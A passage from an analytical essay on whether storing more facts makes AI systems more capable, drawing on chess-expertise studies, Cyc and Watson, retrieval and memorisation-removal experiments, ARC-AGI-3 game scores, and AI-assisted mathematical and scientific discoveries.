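Privacy limits what the copies can share. Suppose two law firms use copies of the same model, and one firm's copy learns from a client's confidential contract. If the developer trains the shared model on that contract, the other firm's copy might reproduce parts of it, as commercial models have done with copyrighted books. Notes and databases are safer because a firm can keep its own, decide who may search them, and delete an entry when a client asks.

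Averaging weight changes partly protects the privacy of training data. DiLoCo descends from federated averaging, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google developed so that phones could train a shared model by uploading only weight changes, not their users' data. But in 2019 Ligeng Zhu and colleagues showed that someone who sees the changes from a small amount of data can sometimes reconstruct the original pictures or text.

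Lee reasonably expects machines to be specialised because companies keep much of their knowledge private. Patel thinks the most valuable things a model could learn at work are how a particular organisation operates and where its projects tend to go wrong. Companies have good reason to keep this knowledge from their competitors. A firm can share it among its own copies of a model, but a developer who wants one model to learn every job would first have to persuade firms to disclose it.

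## Whether knowing more facts makes a system more capable

A learner who has memorised 5,000 Hungarian words can still get lost in the first minute of a conversation. The claim that memory for facts is useful and the claim that it gives machines a decisive advantage both assume that stored facts help a system do more than repeat them. Psychologists have tested this assumption on human experts, and engineers have tested it on machines, sometimes unintentionally.

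### What a chess master remembers

In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a chess master, a good amateur and a beginner a series of chess positions, each for five seconds, and asked them to rebuild each one from memory. When the positions came from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly on the first attempt, the amateur about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the pieces were on random squares, the master did no better than the beginner.

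So the master's memory was nothing special in general. On a real board he recognised familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remembered each group as one chunk. (Fernand Gobet and Simon later pooled many such experiments and found that strong players keep a small advantage even on random boards, probably because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance.)

Simon and Kevin Gilmartin estimated that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks. People often quote 50,000, which is not far from the 42,000 words that an average young American knows. Memorising 50,000 chunks would take 111 hours at Simon's eight seconds each, or about 3,300 hours at four minutes each, Nielsen's lower estimate for keeping a fact for 20 years. But Simon and Chase thought that a master had spent 10,000 to 50,000 hours looking at chess positions, so even on the slower estimate, memorising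 takes up no more than a third of that time. The rest presumably goes into finding out which patterns matter and what to do when one appears. Nobody has a list of the 50,000 chunks to give a student, so being able to memorise them easily would not have saved the master much time.

Chase and Simon's experiment can't show that the chunks make the master play well, because he might have picked them up as a by-product of playing well. Chess programs are a better test, since engineers can vary how much a program has learned and how far it looks ahead. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind reported in 2018, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish, a conventional program, about 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six. Its network had learned from playing itself which positions looked promising, and this more than made up for examining a thousandth as many positions.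 In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to choose moves without looking ahead, and it reached a grandmaster's rating in fast games against people online.

Learned patterns can therefore replace an enormous amount of calculation, and an owner can copy them along with the weights, which supports the usefulness claim. But a chess game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before, so these networks must have generalised rather than looked up stored positions. A file listing a million games would not have given them that ability.

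### Baseball, fires and forecasts

In 1988, Donna Recht and Lauren Leslie published a well-known experiment with 64 pupils in the first years of secondary school. Half were good readers and half were poor readers, and half of each group knew a lot about baseball. They all read an account of half an inning, then acted it out with wooden figures on a model field and retold it in words. The poor readers who knew a lot about baseball did better than the good readers who didn't.

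This is strong evidence that knowledge of a subject helps people understand texts about it, but it gives no reason to expect the baseball fans to do well with a text about cooking. The fans also knew how the game works, including why a runner on third base runs for home after a long fly ball is caught. That knowledge is more useful for understanding the story than a list of past scores. Since Recht and Leslie did not choose who knew baseball, some of the difference may come from the fans' greater interest in the story.

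A larger study suggests that facts help more once a reader has enough of them. In 2019 Tenaha O'Reilly and colleagues tested 3,534 high-school students on what they knew about ecology and then on how well they understood texts about it. Among students below a certain level of knowledge, knowing slightly more made only a small difference to understanding. Among those above it, understanding rose steeply with knowledge. If the same is true of machines, loading a whole subject at once would help them much more than loading a few facts.

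In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Sotala uses research on experts to ask how far AI could surpass people. He treats expertise as a stock of mental representations that tell someone what to notice, what to expect and what to do. He retells the case of a firefighter who ordered his crew out of a house because a kitchen fire seemed too hot and too quiet, and didn't respond normally to water. The floor then collapsed into a burning basement. The firefighter had no facts about the basement to recall, not even that it existed, but he had seen enough kitchen fires to sense that this one wasn't normal.

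Experience produces this kind of skill only where people find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters get an answer the next day and become very good. Clinical psychologists and court judges rarely get a clear one, and research that Sotala cites puts them among professions that perform badly. A machine that had stored every case a judge heard would have the same problem unless someone also recorded how the cases turned out. With those records, the copies of a model could learn from far more outcomes than any single judge sees.

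Sotala argues that using more data than a decision needs brings no advantage, because an expert learns to pick out the few cues that matter. His other main example is a forecasting contest in which the best volunteers, most of whom had no special expertise in the questions, reportedly did about 30% better than intelligence analysts with access to secret information. The agencies have never confirmed this. One volunteer had to judge whether investigators would find polonium in Yasser Arafat's remains. He didn't know whether polonium could survive in a body for years, so he looked it up, then listed the ways it could have got there. He needed enough general knowledge to ask the right questions, and could find the answers elsewhere. Sotala thinks an AI could gain a major advantage here by following up many such questions in parallel, which has more to do with attention than with storage.

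### Cyc and Watson

In "On the Thresholds of Knowledge", first presented in 1987, Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum argued that a program's performance depends mainly on the specific knowledge it can use, and much less on its method of reasoning. They counted concepts, methods and rules of thumb as knowledge, along with facts. They also argued that a program facing an unfamiliar problem has to use general knowledge or draw analogies from distant fields. The expert systems of the time could do neither. Lenat liked to cite a program for diagnosing skin diseases that concluded a rusty car had measles when it was given the car's details.

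Lenat's remedy was Cyc, a project he had started in 1984 to write down common sense as statements in formal logic, for example, that people stop buying things after they die. He and Feigenbaum hoped that by the mid-1990s Cyc would have enough knowledge to learn mostly by reading. By 2017 it contained about 24.5 million statements, which had taken more than 1,000 person-years to write. Companies found some uses for it, but it never began to learn mostly by reading, and its builders kept adding knowledge by hand.

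The statements were easy to store but harder to use. If any two of 24.5 million statements might together answer a question, there are about 300 trillion pairs to consider. A general program for logical reasoning was far too slow, so Lenat's team wrote more than a thousand special-purpose ones. The team also faced Scott's problem with the chess grandmaster, because much of what people know about everyday life is hard to state.

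Language models can now handle many of the everyday questions that Cyc was meant to answer because they have learned from an enormous range of text. This fits Lenat and Feigenbaum's view that a general system needs broad knowledge, but it counts against the idea that people can supply that knowledge one statement at a time.

IBM's Watson is the closest thing to a public test of a machine with a huge store of facts. In 2011 it beat the two most successful players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, with about 200 million pages of text in storage and no connection to the Internet. For each clue it produced many possible answers, scored them in many ways, and pressed the buzzer only if the best one scored high enough. A store of text can't play *Jeopardy!* by itself, so much of IBM's four years of work on the game went into finding and scoring answers.

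The final clue of the first Jeopardy! game, in the category "U.S. Cities", described a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. The correct answer was Chicago, which has O'Hare and Midway, but Watson answered Toronto. The 200 million pages it had stored almost certainly contained both facts, but it failed to connect them to the clue.

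IBM then adapted Watson for medicine, with poor results. MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Texas, spent about $62 million on a Watson project and stopped before using it to treat patients. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect advice from the company's cancer program. A quiz question has one known answer, while a doctor has to decide which of many facts apply to a patient with a messy medical record. Watson shows that a machine could beat people at recalling facts without being much use in a profession that depends on them, though later systems that read doctors' notes better might not fail in the same way.

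### Separating facts from reasoning

New language models usually know more and reason better than older ones, but this doesn't show that the knowledge causes the reasoning. A developer who spends more on training tends to make the network larger, show it more text and give it more practice at solving problems at the same time, and any of these could explain the improvement. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the model that led its test of factual recall in October also led on complex reasoning and scientific tasks. But that model was second to Claude Opus 5.5 at coding, and it trailed at least three models on a test of office-type work, where knowing a lot might seem useful.

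Researchers can get around this problem by changing the facts available to a model without changing its weights. In 2021 DeepMind built RETRO, a language model that could consult a database of two trillion tokens as it wrote. It predicted text about as well as GPT-3, which has 25 times as many parameters. Two years later Tobias Norlund and colleagues found that much of the benefit came from passages in the database that overlapped with the test text, so the model was partly copying. In 2024 Rulin Shao and colleagues found that enlarging a model's database kept improving its results, and that a small model with a large database could beat a bigger model without one on questions that depend on knowledge. These experiments support the claim that access to more facts is useful for such questions, but they are much weaker evidence that it improves reasoning.

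Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, did the opposite and removed memorised material from a finished model, OLMo-2 7B, which is open and has 7 billion parameters. Their method relies on how much the model's predictions worsen, on average, when its weights change slightly. If a change adds 1 unit of error to each of 100 passages, the average is 1 unit. If a different change adds 20 units to one memorised passage and nothing to the other 99, the average is only 0.2 units, even though it damages that one passage far more. A low average is therefore a sign that few passages depend on that part of the weights.

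The researchers estimated these averages from about 20 million tokens of text, then removed the low-scoring parts of the weights from three layers of the network. Before this, the model could recite 99.9% of a set of passages that it had memorised. Afterwards it could recite 3.4%. Other abilities suffered much less:

| Task | Share of original accuracy that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
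| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell most on uncommon facts. It fell by 78% for naming the heads of companies but hardly changed for naming countries' largest cities.

The loss of arithmetic is the most surprising result. In one example, the model had to find the total number of sheep in three cities. Both the original and edited models correctly found that the cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but the edited model then added these up to 220 instead of 260. Small models may have memorised many sums as if they were facts. Merullo and colleagues also consider that the model may instead have precise machinery for arithmetic that few other tasks use. Their method removes whatever is rarely used, so the result fits both explanations.

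The result supports keeping a machine's facts in a file. The edited model had forgotten a good deal, but it could still use a fact supplied in its context window. Retrieval depends on this ability, and Karpathy's proposal for a small cognitive core would lead us to expect it. The result only weakly supports his further suspicion that stored facts hinder a model, since the edited model's logical reasoning stayed roughly level on average and improved on only some of the tests.

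A companion experiment with image classifiers did show harm from memorising. The researchers gave 10% of the training pictures random labels, so the network could only learn those labels by heart. After the edit, the share of memorised labels it repeated fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. But nearly all of these labels were wrong, so the result doesn't show that forgetting true facts would help.

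The more serious limitation is that the language model was edited after it had finished learning, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have learned to reason without those facts. A model might need to see millions of facts to learn how to reason about them. OLMo-2 7B also reasoned poorly, scoring 23.4% on one multiple-choice maths test even before the edit, so a much stronger model might depend on its facts in ways that this experiment could not detect.

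In 2024, Laura Ruis and colleagues estimated which training documents had most influenced a model's answers. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For maths questions they seldom did, but many showed how to solve that type of problem with a formula or code. The same documents helped with many different maths questions. This suggests that models learn to reason much more from worked methods than from lists of facts. Li's tests of 93 models also suggest this, because small models have become much better at reasoning without becoming able to recall more obscure facts.

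### Games that need no facts

ARC-AGI-3 is a test designed to make knowledge almost useless. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026. Its 135 simple turn-based games come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The games require only what the foundation calls core knowledge, such as objects, counting and basic geometry. People with no preparation could solve all of them.

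The score depends on how many actions a player uses. For each level it is:

(human actions / model's actions)²

The human baseline is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players, and a model can score at most 100% on each level. A model that needs 100 actions where that player needed 10 scores 1%.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that no leading model reached 1% at the launch. The harsh scoring formula only partly explains these results. The foundation planned to cut models off at five times the number of actions humans took, and a model that barely finished a level within that limit would score 4% on it. If the limit applied, a model with a total score of 0.37% failed at least nine-tenths of the levels, allowing for the extra weight that later levels carry.

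Scores then rose very quickly. The table lists them in order of release:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The middle of this list comes from Alberto's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6* and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The last score is from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September.

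The low scores are good evidence that knowledge isn't enough to deal with something new. GPT-5.5 recalled more than any other model on Artificial Analysis' factual test in April 2026, but it could do almost nothing with these games. Knowledge of a particular game did not carry over to others, either. With software that researchers had written by hand for one known game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

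Knowing more facts is the least likely of several possible explanations for the rise in game scores. Between April and September, the best accuracy on the factual test rose from 57% to 67%, while the best score on the games rose from under 1% to 62.7%. ARC Prize reports that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of it, which suggests that the models became better at reasoning.

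Opus 5 may also have practiced for ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic developed it after the test's format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles, though nobody outside the company knows whether it did. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. If practice explains much of the improvement on ARC-AGI-3, stored experience was useful after all, but the model would have gained more skill than intelligence by Chollet's definition, which divides by experience.

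Another kind of memory made a large difference. ARC Prize's standard test lets a model keep only the notes that it chooses to write for itself. In a second version, OpenAI's software also preserved the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condensed it when it grew too long. Astra did far better with its reasoning preserved:

| Reasoning effort | Standard test | Reasoning preserved |
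|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI had already noticed this with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the model finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first under the official rules. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's score with these settings as 38.3%, against 7.8% officially. That is roughly a fivefold increase, rather than the threefold one in OpenAI's title, so the two figures may not come from the same set of games.

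The title of Constantin's (2026) article, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher score to the surrounding software. That is partly fair, and comparisons between companies should use the standard test. But the settings contain no information about the games. They let the model remember what it has already worked out, which people can do without special software. Chollet accepted such settings as long as they are general, available to every customer and clearly reported.

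Memory helped a great deal with these games, but it was memory of the last few minutes, not a stock of facts. This is some of the best evidence for Sotala's suggestion, in his 2012 survey, that a larger working memory would help a digital mind, but it doesn't support the argument from the vocabulary list.

ARC Prize doesn't regard a near-perfect score on its games as proof of general intelligence. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that the games are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect, while most real problems are more open. Most real problems also reward knowledge, which these games exclude by design. The test can show that a system reasons well without facts, but not how much more it would achieve with them.

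### Joining facts from different fields

A system that knows everything ought to have its greatest advantage in scientific discovery, because no person can read more than a tiny part of what scientists publish. Don Swanson, an information scientist in Chicago, gave the classic example in 1986. In people with Raynaud's syndrome, cold makes the blood vessels in the fingers close up. Some medical papers reported that these patients tend to have thick blood with cells that clump together easily. Other papers reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and reduces clumping. The two groups of researchers hardly ever cited each other, and nobody seemed to have connected their findings until Swanson did and proposed that fish oil might help.

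A trial with 32 patients partly bore him out in 1989. Fish oil delayed attacks in people who had Raynaud's on its own, but not in those whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease.

The reasoning in this case was simple enough for any doctor, but no one before Swanson had read both sets of papers. The case is the best historical evidence that broad knowledge can produce something new. A machine that had read all the medical literature would have had both halves of the answer.

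In 2023 Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why language models had memorised so much but made few discoveries by connecting facts. Patel thought a person of ordinary intelligence who knew that much would constantly notice connections. In 2025 Gwern Branwen suggested that models miss them because they only work on what someone asks, whereas people's minds wander and occasionally join two things that nobody had connected. He proposed having a model compare random pairs of ideas when it is not otherwise in use, and keep the interesting ones.

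A rough calculation shows why it is difficult for a model to find useful connections between facts. A model with a million research findings in memory has about 500 billion pairs to compare. If one chip needs a second for each pair, 16,000 chips would need about a year, which a large company could afford. Suppose that one pair in ten million is worth a scientist's time, so there are 50,000 good ones. If the model wrongly approves one in every thousand of the others, it will produce 500 million bad suggestions, or 10,000 for every good one. To reduce that to ten for every good one, the model could wrongly approve only one pair in a million. More facts would make the list of pairs longer without making the model better at judging them.

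Some later successes look like Swanson's. In February 2025 José Penadés, a biologist at Imperial College London, asked a Google system called AI co-scientist why certain pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria turn up in so many species. In two days it proposed that they use tails from different viruses to enter different bacteria. Penadés's team had reached the same answer after years of work but had not yet published it. It later emerged that the system had access to an earlier paper by the team that contained an important part of the answer. Penadés said that the parts of the answer had all been public, but separately. The system had also generated and compared many hypotheses, so breadth of knowledge and search both contributed, as did the expert's precise question.

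In other cases a model has found the whole answer in print. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists Erdős's problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, and Weil deleted his post. The mistake was embarrassing, but the search was useful because mathematicians interested in these problems had overlooked the papers. A model that can read widely in several languages and recognise an answer in unfamiliar notation is much better than an ordinary search engine at finding such papers.

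A few months later, models began to solve some of the problems themselves. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 and a program for writing checkable proofs solved Erdős problem 728 with little human help. The mathematician Terence Tao considered this a milestone, though he noted that earlier papers had proved similar results by similar methods. He also warned that people hear about the successes and not the failures, and estimated the real success rate at perhaps one or two percent. With several hundred problems open, even that rate gives a handful of solutions to anyone with the resources to try them all, so running many copies of a model may have mattered more than what each copy knew.

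The harder problems solved since then must have depended more on reasoning. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for decades. The conjecture is that in any network that stays in one piece when you cut any single link, you can always choose a set of loops that together use every link exactly twice. No one could settle this by combining two published facts, because a proof needs a long chain of correct steps.

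Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol could draw on partial results and methods that generations of mathematicians had published for problems of this kind. A reasoner without them would have had to invent them. The same model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, where there was no literature to draw on. Part of the gap arose because its reasoning was discarded after each move in the official test, but even with its reasoning preserved, it scored only 38.3% on games that untrained people can solve. The model seems to have reasoned much better in a field where it knew a great deal. To find out how much that knowledge contributed, researchers would have to repeat Merullo's experiment on a model of this strength, remove what it knows about networks, and see whether it could still find the proof.
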